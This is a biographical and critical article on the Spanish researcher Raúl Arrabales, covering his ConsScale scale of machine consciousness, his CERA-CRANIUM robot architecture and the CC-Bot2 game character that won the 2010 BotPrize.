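# Raúl Arrabales: from machine-consciousness research to industry

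## Education, early jobs and the doctorate at Carlos III

Raúl Arrabales Moreno is a Spanish computer scientist and psychologist who worked from 2006 to 2011 on machine consciousness, a field in which researchers study consciousness by modelling it in machines and ask whether machines could have it. They know him for ConsScale, a scale that ranks artificial agents by cognitive skills associated with consciousness, and for CERA-CRANIUM, a software architecture for controlling robots and game characters. In 2010 he and his colleague Jorge Muñoz won the 2K BotPrize, a contest in which judges playing a shooting game try to tell software players from human ones. He received his doctorate from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid in 2011, moved into data science and consulting, and since 2025 has been an analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. Most public information about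 his education and jobs comes from the *Curriculum Vitae* on his website, which he started in 2006.

### A young field and its vocabulary

Machine consciousness barely existed as a discipline when Arrabales entered it. A review of the field by Gamez (2008) listed ten workshops, the earliest in 2001. In *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance took the series of meetings as evidence of "a swiftly emerging field". Some attendees wanted machines with the outward behaviour associated with consciousness, others modelled its cognitive characteristics, and a few, Gamez noted, hoped to create phenomenal states, meaning machines that feel something.

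The difference between those aims rests on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. Access consciousness means that information is available to a system for reasoning, report and the control of behaviour. A driver who sees a red light, brakes, and can say afterwards why, had access to the light. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or to feel pain. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Development of Consciousness in Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2011), Arrabales lists three generally accepted properties of qualia. They are ineffable, since nobody can acquire one by description. They are private, so two people who both report seeing red might have quite different experiences. They are also structured, in that visual experiences resemble one another in ways that they do not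 resemble sounds.

David Chalmers called the question of why any physical process is accompanied by experience the "hard problem". He counted explaining attention, memory or verbal report among the "easy problems", which are easy only in the sense that a scientist knows what an answer would look like.

In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988, many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain at the same time. A selection mechanism lets through very few contents at a time, and a content becomes conscious when it is broadcast to all the other processes, which can then use it. Conscious thought is therefore serial, although the processes beneath it run in parallel. The theory appeals to engineers because a program can select and broadcast information. Its critics reply that it explains what information does in a mind but leaves out experience.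 Arrabales did not dispute this gap. In a 2026 post, *Should We Solve Access Consciousness Before the Hard Problem?*, he writes that he had worked on access consciousness because he wanted to improve AI systems, but that phenomenal consciousness was what had always intrigued him.

*Consciousness Evolves Besides Genetics* (2009), Ana María Jaramillo's interview with Arrabales, shows how little the field had built by the end of the decade. Asked how close anyone had come to the goal, he answered "Not much" and cited CRONOS, a project with about £315,000 of funding. Its humanoid robot had to knock over an object but had not been programmed with a way to do it. The robot tried out actions in a physics simulator until it found a suitable one, then performed it with its real arm. Arrabales thought the researchers could therefore say that the robot imagined its actions, without putting the word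 in quotation marks. Jaramillo was less impressed, since in her view a program had run a simulation and then chosen an action.

### Engineering, underwater robots and television

Arrabales studied computer engineering at the Polytechnic University of Madrid from 1994 to 1998 and began a second degree, in computer science, at Carlos III in 1999. In 2000 and 2001 he also worked for IBM Spain as a web producer, setting up extranets, private websites the company used to deal with its business partners.

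Arrabales held his first research post in Ireland, at the University of Limerick's Mobile and Marine Robotics Research Centre. He worked there on an Erasmus grant from September 2001 to June 2002, supervised by Daniel Toal. The project, supported by a grant from the state agency Enterprise Ireland, concerned artificial intelligence for an autonomous underwater vehicle intended for filming and inspection. His CV lists him as an undergraduate during this period but gives 2001 as the end of his degree; presumably the exchange year completed it.

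He spent the next four years working for companies that sent television over telecommunications networks, rather than going on to a doctorate. In 2002 and 2003 he was a technical consultant on internet television and video on demand at Krop Audiovisual, part of the aerospace group EADS. At nCUBE he advised prospective customers in Europe and supported existing ones across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 2004 he became a project manager at C-COR, where his projects included video-on-demand systems at the Spanish operators ONO and Telefónica. In 2005 he moved to T-Online's Spanish business, which traded as Ya.com, to manage the introduction of "triple play", the sale of telephone, internet and television as one service. He also took a master's degree in computer science at Carlos III in 2004 and 2005 while working. His CV is the only source for this period, and it lists some of the employers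 with the names of their later owners, CommScope and Orange, as well.

### A strange thesis in an applied group

In 2006 he returned to Carlos III, where he stayed for six years. He told Jaramillo that he had wanted to write a thesis on artificial intelligence and had found the real field quite unlike the films. He favored strong AI, the old goal of building a machine with a mind, which most researchers had given up as too difficult. He found it more interesting than areas "where they only speak about algorithms".

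Arrabales joined CAOS, the Control Learning and Systems Optimization Group, which had split off from an older group at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid in 2004. It worked mostly on subjects such as machine learning, predictive control, optimisation and time series forecasting. Its head, Araceli Sanchis de Miguel, supervised the thesis with Agapito Ledezma Espino. Ledezma's publications at the university cover ensembles of classifiers (sets of learned models whose predictions are combined), traffic sign recognition, driver assistance and the modelling of opponents in simulated robot football. The supervisors had a little common ground with Arrabales in agent modelling, which describes how a program or robot behaves, but not in consciousness. Another student, José Antonio Iglesias, had completed a thesis on agent modelling under them a year before Arrabales's defence. In his acknowledgements,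 Arrabales thanks them for supporting "such a particular thesis" and for occasionally bringing him down "from the limbo of philosophy to the real world of engineering".

As a researcher and assistant professor, Arrabales taught a course on language processors, the programs that translate code, every academic year from 2006–07 to 2011–12. He also taught artificial intelligence in business and, in 2010–11, the theory of computation and the use of AI for controlling systems.

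Much of the group's funded research concerned roads. From 2007 to 2010 Arrabales was an investigator on a project under Spain's national research plan to detect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. A project on detecting moving objects with ensembles of classifiers followed in 2011, and then one that analysed manoeuvres in city traffic for driver-assistance systems. He supervised students on related problems, including a simulator of urban traffic and a pedestrian detector. The road work had something in common with his thesis, whose test robot also had to combine data from sonar, contact panels and a camera into one picture of its surroundings. A smaller contract, for software that corrected postal addresses, came from Sigma Data Services, which Arrabales later thanked for supporting his doctorate.

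### Helsinki and Sussex

Nobody at CAOS specialised in consciousness, so Arrabales looked for specialists abroad. In August 2008 he was an intern at Nokia Research Center in Helsinki under Pentti Haikonen, who had designed an architecture for conscious machines and developed a few microchips as a first step towards building it in hardware. Trung Doan, in *Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines*, gives the example of a camera pointed at a yellow ball. A preprocessor circuit turns the image into an array of, say, 10,000 signals, and the machine's perception starts from those. Arrabales admired Haikonen's ideas but did not share his confidence, and told Jaramillo that he did not think anyone could yet build a fully conscious, human-like machine.

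During the internship, Arrabales helped to organise a workshop that Haikonen held at the centre on 21 and 22 August. Arrabales's report, *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008*, is enthusiastic. He wrote that in two years in the field he had never before taken part in a rigorous discussion of it. He found a small community prepared to question its own principles, and he expected "remarkable results in the short term". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was less enthusiastic. In *Machine Consciousness (report from the Nokia Workshop)* (2008), he called many of the talks interesting but said that the gathering alone would probably not have brought him to Finland.

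The workshop also helped the thesis in a practical way, by giving Arrabales an expert audience for his scale. *ConsScale* (Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel, 2008) treated consciousness as a matter of degree rather than an on/off property, and proposed a linear scale for artificial agents. The programme also included a talk by Haikonen on the role of qualia, a subject on which the thesis later follows him closely.

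For his second, longer stay, Arrabales was a visiting research fellow at the University of Sussex in 2009, under Anil Seth and Owen Holland. His CV gives the dates as "06-10/2019", evidently a slip for 2009, because the same entry is headed "Semester 2009", Carlos III gave him a travel award for Britain in 2009, and he thanks both hosts in his 2011 thesis. He names the Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science as his host institution. According to Seth's news page at the University of Sussex, the centre was created in June 2009 and opened in April 2010, so Arrabales would have been there at its very beginning.

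Seth had written a doctorate on artificial evolution and worked at the Neurosciences Institute in La Jolla, California, before returning to Sussex. Holland, a roboticist previously at Essex, had edited the volume *Machine Consciousness* in 2003. Arrabales credits their help with letting him "glimpse a way to the end of this thesis". He does not say what the help was, but the text contains some clues. He relies on Seth for the argument that synthetic models of the mechanisms behind consciousness can teach us something about conscious minds. He takes synthetic phenomenology, his method for dealing with experience in machines, from Ron Chrisley, another Sussex researcher whom he thanks.

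### Six working hypotheses

Because the word "consciousness" covers so many things, Arrabales opens the thesis by declaring what he will assume. There are six assumptions:

1. Phenomenal consciousness, and not only access, can be studied in artificial systems.
2. Consciousness has a function: it integrates information and helps a creature to adapt.
3. Consciousness is a process and not a property of matter.
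4. Conscious processing is the tip of an iceberg of unconscious processing.
5. Consciousness can be studied scientifically.
6. The level of consciousness of an artificial system can be measured.

He warns that some of these are very controversial and that he does not expect to test them all conclusively. The iceberg is the least troublesome. Arrabales supports it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can play draughts as well as an adult with comparative ease but struggle to match a one-year-old in perception and movement. He concludes that artificial agents lack the right design more than computing power, so a thesis about consciousness could reasonably focus on a software architecture.

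Arrabales's claim that consciousness has a function contradicts epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is a by-product of brain processes and causes nothing. On that view, a creature that felt no pain would behave exactly like one that did, as long as its brain registered the damage. Arrabales answers that evolution selected the mechanisms of subjective experience because they help animals survive in complex surroundings, and he cites Haikonen for the stronger claim that there is no consciousness without qualia. The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because experience might have come along with useful brain processes without being useful itself. The philosopher Frank Jackson had made this reply in 1982, using the example of a polar bear's heavy coat, whose weight doesn't help the bear but comes with the warmth that does.

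By December 2008, Arrabales already held that consciousness is a process, as he said in an interview that the Spanish publication Tercera Cultura ran that month and that appeared in English as *Robotic Consciousness* (2009). If he is right, any hardware that can perform the required computation can support consciousness. He also discusses the rival theory of Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose, who trace experience to quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons. If they are right, an ordinary computer will never be conscious, however good its program. Building consciousness in software depends on Arrabales's view being correct, and his thesis had no experiment that could settle the question. He told Jaramillo that his conviction that conscious machines are possible was "just a belief, but not science", and would become science when he had built one and could show it.

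The remaining assumptions raise a problem of evidence, because science relies on observations that anyone can check, and only the subject has access to an experience. Arrabales borrows a way around this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating people's reports as evidence of what they believe about their experience, without presuming that the beliefs are true. Synthetic phenomenology extends the idea to machines. The machine produces a specification of what it is supposedly experiencing, and the researcher can compare this with a person's report of the same stimulus and also inspect the machine's internal workings. Arrabales adds that the specification has scientific value whether or not the machine really has phenomenal states. This makes the work possible but narrows the first hypothesis, since researchers can find out whether a program registers motion in a series of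 still images as a person does, but not whether the motion feels like anything to the program.

He made a similar choice about measurement, which he calls a controversial topic. Doctors' scales for patients with impaired consciousness rely on physiology, so they are no use for a robot. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi had proposed a quantity, Φ, that measures how far a system integrates information, but Arrabales regarded it as aimed solely at the hard problem. He preferred to measure the cognitive abilities that belong to the easy problems, because he thought engineers should not attack the hard problem while the easy ones were unsolved. This is a sensible order of work, but it means that a high score is a measure of abilities, and reading it as a degree of experience requires a further argument connecting the two.

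The records of Universidad Carlos III de Madrid confirm that Arrabales defended his thesis on 7 February 2011 at the Leganés campus. Pedro Isasi Viñuela chaired the board of examiners, José Manuel Molina López was its secretary, and the other members were Rafael Martínez Tomás, Juan Manuel Corchado Rodríguez and Antonio Chella. Chella was the one examiner known for work on machine consciousness. He had edited the collection *Artificial Consciousness* (2007) with Riccardo Manzotti and was editor in chief of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. According to an older version of his CV, Arrabales graduated summa cum laude with the additional title of European Doctorate. Spanish universities gave that title to candidates who had spent at least three months at an institution elsewhere in Europe, written part of the thesis in another European language and faced an examiner from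 abroad. Arrabales had spent the required months in Sussex and written the introduction and conclusions of his largely Spanish thesis in English, and Chella had come from Italy to examine him.

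## The doctoral research: a scale and an architecture

Arrabales developed ConsScale and CERA-CRANIUM for his doctorate. Both are meant for artificial agents, meaning any robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them. With his supervisors, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis, he published a paper on CERA, the architecture's control design, in 2007 and the first papers on the scale in 2008.

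### Thirteen levels

*Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*, which Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis wrote for a workshop in Estoril in May 2008, explained why tests designed for people and animals do not carry over to machines. A program has no real thalamus or cortex for a neuroscientist to examine. It does not grow up in a human culture, so its behaviour follows other patterns, and the agents of the time could not accurately describe an inner life in words. The paper proposed looking for functions instead. One was "integrative consciousness", its term for whatever useful function phenomenal consciousness serves in animals. This approach made it possible to discuss what experience is for without deciding whether a machine has any. For example, when someone recognises a friend's face, access consciousness makes the recognition available, but a social creature also needs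 a feeling of familiarity, or at least a flag that does the same job.

The paper the three presented at Nokia in August 2008 set out the levels in order, each including all those below it. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues modelled the order on the evolution of animals and the development of children. The table lists the levels as they appear in the thesis, with the score an agent receives for completing each one and having no skills beyond it.

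| Level | What the agent gains | What it can typically do | Living comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 Disembodied | Nothing; it has no clear boundary | Nothing | Amino acid in a protein | 0 |
| 0 Isolated | A body | Nothing | Isolated chromosome | 0 |
| 1 Decontrolled | Sensors and actuators that do not work together | Nothing | Dead bacterium | 0 |
| 2 Reactive | A fixed link from sensing to action | Reflexes | Virus | 0.18 |
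| 3 Adaptive | Memory, and sensors for its own state | Learn new reflexes | Earthworm | 2.22 |
| 4 Attentional | Attention | Pursue or flee a chosen target | Fish | 12.21 |
| 5 Executive | Memory for several tasks at once | Switch between goals | Four-legged mammal | 41.23 |
| 6 Emotional | Assessment of its own state | Apply a lesson to new tasks | Monkey | 101.08 |
| 7 Self-conscious | A model of itself | Recognise itself, use tools | Child of 18 months | 200.03 |
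| 8 Empathic | Models of others | Imitate, cooperate, make tools | Chimpanzee | 341.45 |
| 9 Social | Accurate communication | Lie, develop a culture | Child of four | 524.54 |
| 10 Human-like | Accurate verbal report | Pass the Turing test | Adult human | 745.74 |
| 11 Super-conscious | Several streams of consciousness | Hold several conscious conversations at once | None known | 1000 |

Neighbouring levels often differ in generality. Arrabales Moreno imagines a loading robot that has had trouble with weights above 500 kilograms. At level 5 it would learn a rule for the task in hand, while at level 6 it would develop something like a fear of heavy loads and avoid them in tasks it had never tried. From level 6 upwards, the order also follows four steps in the growth of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others: "I know", "I know I know", "I know you know"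 and "I know you know I know".

Each level from 2 upwards has a list of cognitive skills, and the thesis lists 48 in total. Arrabales arranges them as a partially ordered set, which means that some skills depend on others but many pairs have no order between them. For example, an agent must already keep an up-to-date map of its own body to recognise itself. A skill can depend only on skills from lower levels.

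### Rating an agent

The standard procedure requires a working agent. The evaluator inspects the agent's program for the architectural parts, lists what the agent can perceive and do in its environment, and turns each general skill into a behaviour that an observer could check. Where possible, tests for the higher skills should be impossible to pass without the lower ones. Arrabales warns that observers tend to see mental states where there are none, and that an agent that learns may earn a different rating later.

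An evaluator can also use a simplified procedure, reading a description of the design and assuming that everything in it works. This takes little time and lets the evaluator rate a system nobody has built. Arrabales calls the result an approximation, probably a very optimistic one.

From the list of skills the evaluator calculates the CQS, or ConsScale Quantitative Score, in three steps. The first gives each level i a mark between 0 and 1:

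Lᵢ = (n + J − Jᵢ)³ / 10³, or 0 if n = 0

Here n is the number of that level's skills the agent has, Jᵢ is the number the level contains, and J is 10, the length of the longest list in the version that introduced the score. Because of the cube, each further skill on a level adds more than the last, which represents the benefit of skills working together. The second step combines the marks:

CLS = (L₂/1)² + (L₃/2)² + (L₄/3)² + … + (L₁₁/10)²

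The divisors make low levels count for far more than high ones. The last step stretches the total, which cannot exceed about 1.55, over a range from 0 to 1000:

CQS = (e^(CLS⁵/K) − 1) / 10, with K = 0.97062765

Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis introduced the score at a conference in Hong Kong in June 2009 and tried it on three simple game characters. One of them, Attentional-Bot, had the only skill then listed at level 2, both level 3 skills and six of the ten level 4 skills. Its marks were 1, 1 and 6³/1000 = 0.216. The sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0052, or about 1.255. Raising this to the fifth power and dividing by K gives 3.21, and e^3.21 is about 24.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 10 gives a CQS of 2.38. Despite its name, Attentional-Bot is a level 3 agent because it lacks four of the level 4 skills.

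The project's *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains how to read such numbers. A pure level 3 agent scores 2.22 and level 4 starts at 12.21, so the sample agent on the page, with 2.69, has a few higher skills but is nowhere near the next level. (The eleven skills listed for it actually give 2.62 by the formulas, a small discrepancy that does not affect its level.)

Because of the weighting, an agent with every skill on the scale except those of level 3 would score only about 4.5 out of 1000. Arrabales intended an effect like this because he wanted the scale to serve as a roadmap. He thought engineers should build empathic machines before social ones, following the order of evolution. He admits that nobody can yet know whether this is a good strategy. If machines can acquire the skills in another order, the score mostly measures how closely they resemble animals.

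### What the ratings say

For the thesis Arrabales evaluated his own game character and four systems by other people. Earlier, using the simplified procedure and the second version of the scale, he had given the four these scores:

- ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of 1966: 0.18, level 2.
- An architecture by Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland that let the robot CRONOS simulate its actions before performing them: 12.24, level 4.
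- LIDA, a model of the mind based mainly on global workspace theory, by Stan Franklin and colleagues: 101.36, level 6.
- Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines: 114.16, level 6.

The scale's most convincing result is ELIZA's score. Arrabales credited ELIZA with a skill from level 9, accurate communication, but it still finished at the bottom because there was almost nothing behind its well-formed sentences. The two highest scores are much less convincing. Nobody had fully built LIDA or Haikonen's machine, so their marks for feelings and abstract learning are based on what the designers planned. CRONOS, whose architecture existed and ran, scored about a ninth as much as Haikonen's design.

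The scale changed several times between 2008 and 2010. The 2008 papers had levels but no score, and the second version added the numbered skills and the CQS. Later in 2009, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis added a radar chart in *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations*. The chart has one axis for each level from 2 to 10, because a single number does not show which skills an agent has. They compared it to a clock face and placed most existing systems within the first three hours. *The Cognitive Development of Machine Consciousness Implementations* then introduced the dependencies between skills. In 2010, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues presented the scale in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as levels for classifying agents and an "orientative numerical score" for comparing them.

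By the time of the thesis, five skills of selection and evaluation had moved down from level 4 to level 3, and the ability to adapt the environment had moved from level 10 to level 9. The four new skills all concerned mental content, such as an inner flow of percepts that the agent can report to itself. *ConsScale Generic Calculator* (Arrabales, 2016) still used this list. The revision makes older scores hard to compare with newer ones. Adaptive-Bot, another of the three game characters, had only the two skills that originally made up level 3. It scored 2.22 in 2009, but on the later list it would drop to level 2 with a score of about 0.2.

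### CERA-CRANIUM

CERA, the control design, has four layers. The lowest contains the software that operates a particular robot's sensors and motors. Above it, the physical layer interprets the sensor readings, the mission layer relates them to a task, and the core layer directs attention. CRANIUM gives the physical and mission layers each their own workspace, where many small programs called specialised processors read and post information at the same time. The arrangement is that of Baars's global workspace theory, but with two workspaces instead of one. Arrabales Moreno separated them to keep processors written for a particular robot's body apart from those written for a task.

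If three neighbouring panels on a robot's bumper register a touch, a processor creates a simple percept for each one, consisting of the reading, the time and the position relative to the robot. A second processor detects that the three percepts are close in time and space and combines them into a complex percept of one obstacle. The mission layer combines complex percepts into walls, rooms and finally a map. If the robot hits something where its map shows free space, another processor creates a "mismatch" percept, which the core layer may attend to. Actions travel in the opposite direction, with the mission layer selecting a behaviour and the physical layer breaking it down into movements. A reflex, such as backing away from an obstacle, needs only the physical layer.

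The core layer influences this process by sending out contexts. A context might specify the part of the visual field between 8 and 14 degrees. Both workspaces then recalculate the activation of every percept, giving more to those closer to the specified region. Percepts with very little activation drop out, which saves computing time, while the strongest go through further rounds of processing until one wins. The core layer receives the winners and uses them to choose the next context.

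Arrabales treats the winning percepts as the system's conscious contents and everything else as unconscious. He also names rules after emotions. "Curiosity" turns attention towards something, and "fear" turns it away. These terms describe what the data and rules do in the program, which would run identically if they had other names.

He wrote the system with Microsoft's Robotics Developer Studio, in which each layer and processor can run as a separate service, on several computers if necessary. One version chased another robot, which it identified as a moving red object. It divided each camera image into 64 segments, checked them all quickly for colour and movement, and processed only a selected region in full, much as the eye sees detail only at the centre of its gaze.

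### The exploring robot

In the exploration test, a simulated Pioneer 3-DX, a wheeled robot with eight forward-facing sonar sensors and ten contact panels, mapped the inside of a building it did not know. Arrabales removed the noise from its distance sensors and gave it its exact position, because he wanted to study attention and not the separate problem of how a robot works out where it is. He compared three versions of the controller:

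| Version | What guides the robot | Area mapped per second |
|---|---|---|
| CCE-1 | Reflexes in the physical layer only | 0.19 m² |
| CCE-2 | Also heads for the most open space nearby, unless a collision threatens | 0.29 m² |
| CCE-3 | Also heads for the largest unexplored area | 0.36 m² |

The full version mapped almost twice as fast as the reflexes alone. All three versions had periods when they discovered almost nothing, because the robot had no overall navigation plan and could get stuck in a room. Arrabales concludes that contexts are an efficient way to combine strategies, because the robot ignores information about a goal it cannot currently pursue, such as the direction of unexplored space while it is avoiding a wall.

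The figures support a weaker conclusion. Each version has better information about where to go than the one before, so we would expect it to explore faster under almost any controller. To isolate the contribution of the architecture, Arrabales would have needed to compare it with a conventional program that used the same rules for finding open and unexplored space. The experiment does show that the layers work together in real time, which was worth establishing for a design with this many simultaneous processes.

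### The program as observer

CC-Observer, the version for the experiment on visual experience, had no robot to control. Arrabales argues that researchers first need a functional description of "artificial qualia", so he does not try to answer directly whether machines can have qualia. He takes apparent motion as his case. A person shown a suitable series of still images reports movement, although nothing in any single image moves. The movement belongs to the observer's experience, which makes it a better subject for comparison than, say, an object's shape.

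A human observer and CC-Observer received the same three visual stimuli. Arrabales compared the person's report with the program's specification of the content it had formed, following the method of synthetic phenomenology. A match would suggest that the program organises its input in a similar way to a person, although a purpose-built motion detector could produce the same description.

### Skills and experience

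The main objection to ConsScale is that it rates skills, and skills cannot show that a machine feels anything. The *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* accepts this. It says the scale is "in principle" only about the "easy problems" and makes no claim about phenomenal consciousness, which researchers can study in parallel as they design more advanced machines.

That is a good defence of the method, but it fits badly with the vocabulary. In the Nokia paper, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues wrote that an agent at level 6 can "to certain extend" be regarded as conscious, and the levels above it have names such as "self-conscious" and "super-conscious". A reader who accepts the FAQ's answer has to read all these terms as names for groups of abilities. "Cognitive power", the phrase used in the 2009 paper with the radar chart, describes what the researchers measured more accurately.

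In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert argues against the view that we might as well call a robot conscious if it behaves enough like a human. He imagines people who receive only symbolic statements about the world through one of their senses. Such a "sensory mimic" might know that the tomato in front of them is red, and act accordingly, without seeing red. If he is right, even an agent that passed every behavioural test up to level 10 could lack the corresponding experiences. A functionalist, who holds that experience is nothing more than the right organisation of processes, would reply that the mimic's internal processes differ from a sighted person's, so inspecting the architecture could tell them apart. ConsScale does include an inspection, but it checks only for broad components such as memory or attention and would miss this kind of difference.

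In *Reviewing Tests for Machine Consciousness* (2019), Aïda Elamrani and Roman Yampolskiy sorted the preceding decade's proposals into tests for a relevant architecture and tests for a particular behaviour. ConsScale belongs partly to each group. Elamrani and Yampolskiy considered behavioural tests easier to carry out but more dependent on human interpretation.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used an architectural approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and developed it further in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025). They derive indicators from several scientific theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, and ask whether a system's internal processes have the properties that are important under each theory. A system that satisfies more indicators is a more serious candidate for consciousness. The Digital Consciousness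 Model, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in 2026, expresses such evidence as probabilities and weights the competing views by their plausibility.

Unlike ConsScale, these assessments estimate how likely a system is to have experiences at all, a question the FAQ sets aside. They need theories of consciousness to connect the evidence to an answer. They also have no ladder from virus to human, so a system can satisfy an indicator associated with sophisticated minds without first having the abilities of an earthworm. That suits language models, which could converse fluently before they had bodies or reflexes and would be marked down heavily on ConsScale for that.

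## From a game-bot prize to data science, teaching and Gartner

The best-known trial of CERA-CRANIUM took place in Unreal Tournament 2004, a commercial game in which players fight one another in virtual arenas. In *Towards Conscious-like Behavior in Computer Game Characters*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009) argued that designing a control system for a bot, a software-controlled character in such a game, is essentially the same task as designing one for an autonomous robot. The game is more convenient for experiments because the bot still has to move about and deal with opponents, but its sensors give exact readings.

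Arrabales first entered the 2K BotPrize in 2009 with CC-Bot1, which did not reach the final. In Softpedia's *At least in a virtual environment*, he said he had lacked time to program a good bot because he was still moving the architecture over from real robots. He had also written CC-Bot1 with Microsoft's robotics tools, which worked badly with Pogamut, the Java library that connects a bot to the game. For 2010, he and Jorge Muñoz, a colleague at Carlos III, rewrote the program in Java as CC-Bot2 and increased its specialised processors from six to twenty. In his thesis, Arrabales calls Muñoz's effort and skill "key" to what followed.

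### The contest

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell its written conversation from a person's. The BotPrize, which began in 2008, uses combat in a video game instead of conversation. In the first two years each judge faced one bot and one human at a time. In 2010 the organisers put everybody into the same match, and the human players judged one another as well as the bots.

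The judges carried a special gun with two kinds of fire that looked identical, one for opponents they thought were bots and the other for opponents they thought were human. A judge who was right killed the opponent and gained ten points, while a judge who was wrong died and lost ten. Only the first such shot at each opponent in a match counted, so judges had reason to watch for a while before deciding. Everyone played under a random name, and the organisers disabled or altered features such as the chat to keep the contest fair.

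Eleven university teams entered the contest, and five bots played in the final at an engineering conference in Copenhagen in August 2010. *Botprize 2010*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes the contest from the point of view of a rival team at the University of Texas at Austin. There were three sessions of four fifteen-minute matches, each with six or seven judges and one or two copies of the game's standard bot.

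Arrabales Moreno explains in his thesis that, to pass the test, a bot had to fool a majority of the judges and seem more human than the least convincing human player. In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Arrabales and Muñoz gave a simpler rule, that more than half of the judgements of a bot had to be "human". If no bot passed, the one with the highest share of "human" judgements won.

### How CC-Bot2 played

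CC-Bot2 used the design from the thesis, in which small processors post information in two shared workspaces and a core layer directs attention. Perception was much easier for the bot than for a robot because Pogamut supplied readings that already had a meaning, such as "player appeared in my field of view", so the bot didn't have to find a player in an image.

*The awakening of conscious bots*, by Arrabales and Muñoz, describes a typical sequence. One processor detects an enemy and posts a percept. Another receives it, decides which enemy to shoot and issues a command to fire. In response, a third processor aims and shoots, and a fourth makes the bot dodge. Dodging has a higher priority than the random wandering the bot does at other times, so the wandering stops.

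Attention matters most when several enemies attack at once. If the core layer has set a context that points to the left, the bot will probably choose a proposal to shoot left over one to shoot right, which then either waits in a queue or disappears. Another processor turns the bot's gaze towards whatever has its attention, a movement that a judge could see.

Arrabales and Muñoz call a task "conscious" when control passes through the core layer and "unconscious" when the mission layer handles it alone. The words describe only the route information takes through the program.

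The bot implemented only part of the architecture. Its emotional rules made it approach events that helped its goals and back away from those that did not. A proper model of emotions, a memory of past episodes, learning and a model of the self were left for CC-Bot3.

### The vote

CC-Bot2 won without passing. Human judges assessed it 44 times and took it for a human 14 times.

| Player | Judgements that took it for a human |
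|---|---|
| CC-Bot2 (Carlos III, Madrid) | 31.82% |
| UT^2 (Texas at Austin) | 27.27% |
| ICE-2010 (Ritsumeikan, Japan) | 23.33% |
| Discordia (Southern Maine) | 17.78% |
| w00t (Freiburg) | 9.30% |
| The game's standard bot, not competing | 35.40% |
| Seven human players | 35.48% to 80.00% |

In *ERCIM News*, Arrabales and Muñoz wrote that their winning bot, CC-Bot2, had "narrowed the gap with human players", but the standard bot that came with the game scored closer to the humans. The thesis's table of results covers only the five entries, so it leaves out the standard bot.

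Schrum and colleagues noticed that neither CC-Bot2 nor the standard bot ever used the judging gun, although the rules allowed it. They concluded that a bot does better not to judge at all than to judge wrongly. Part of CC-Bot2's lead may therefore come from never judging.

The lead was also very small. UT^2 fooled human judges in 9 of 33 judgements, so two fewer mistakes about CC-Bot2 would have produced a tie. The thesis's breakdown by judge implies that one person made seven of the 14 mistakes. Arrabales Moreno thought 44 judgements made the assessment very significant. They are enough to put CC-Bot2 clearly ahead of w00t, but hardly enough to separate it from UT^2 in second place.

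It is unclear whether the architecture won CC-Bot2 the prize, because the contest did not also put the bot before the same judges with its attention mechanism switched off. Arrabales and Muñoz called the mechanism inspired by consciousness the main difference between their bot and the others. They argued that a bot has to settle what to attend to before it can choose its next action as a human would. The Texas team's bot instead fought using neural networks produced by simulated evolution, and replayed recordings of human players when it got stuck. In their post-mortem, the Texas team blamed their loss on trouble with sniping, odd glitches in firing and perhaps too much skill, and summed up the causes as "mostly minutiae".

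Skill at the game was separate from seeming human. In earlier matches, an adaptive version of CC-Bot1 had averaged 18.3 points, slightly fewer than a conventional bot with fixed rules (19.2) and far more than one that learned by trial and error (5.2).

The human scores are also a poor basis for comparison. On average, the seven players convinced one another that they were human only about half the time, and some later admitted that they had sometimes pretended to be bots to make other judges lose points. UT Austin reported that in 2012 UT^2 and MirrorBot, a bot by Mihai Polceanu, each scored 52 percent, while the human players averaged 40 percent. Both bots passed the mark that CC-Bot2 had missed. Judges in this game can only watch how a character moves and shoots, so no score could show that a bot was conscious.

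### Contests and chapters after Copenhagen

According to his CV, Arrabales and Muñoz received A$2,000 and a trip to a studio of the sponsor, 2K. He also lists a second victory for the pair, in the Human-Like Bots competition at an evolutionary computation conference in New Orleans in June 2011, but his CV is the only source for this win. At the 2012 event of the same name, apparently a later edition, Risto Miikkulainen of the Texas team said the aim was to encourage research on characters less predictable and mechanical than those in most games, UT Austin reported.

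The research behind the bot appeared in *Believable Bots*, a book edited by Philip Hingston, who had described the BotPrize in a 2009 journal article. Arrabales, Muñoz, Ledezma, Germán Gutiérrez and Sanchis wrote one chapter, *A Machine Consciousness Approach to the Design of Human-Like Bots* (2012). An online bibliography, *Raúl Arrabales Moreno*, also lists a chapter in the same book, *ConsScale FPS*. FPS stands for first-person shooter, a game played through the character's eyes.

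Arrabales had already adapted ConsScale to such games in his thesis, so evaluators don't have to translate the general skills again for every game of this type. For instance, the ability to pursue or flee a chosen target corresponds to chasing one opponent or running from another. He thought programmers could already give a bot limited forms of attention, learning or planning one at a time, but that bots seemed artificial because nobody had combined these abilities well. With a scale of cognitive skills, a designer could at least see which ones were missing.

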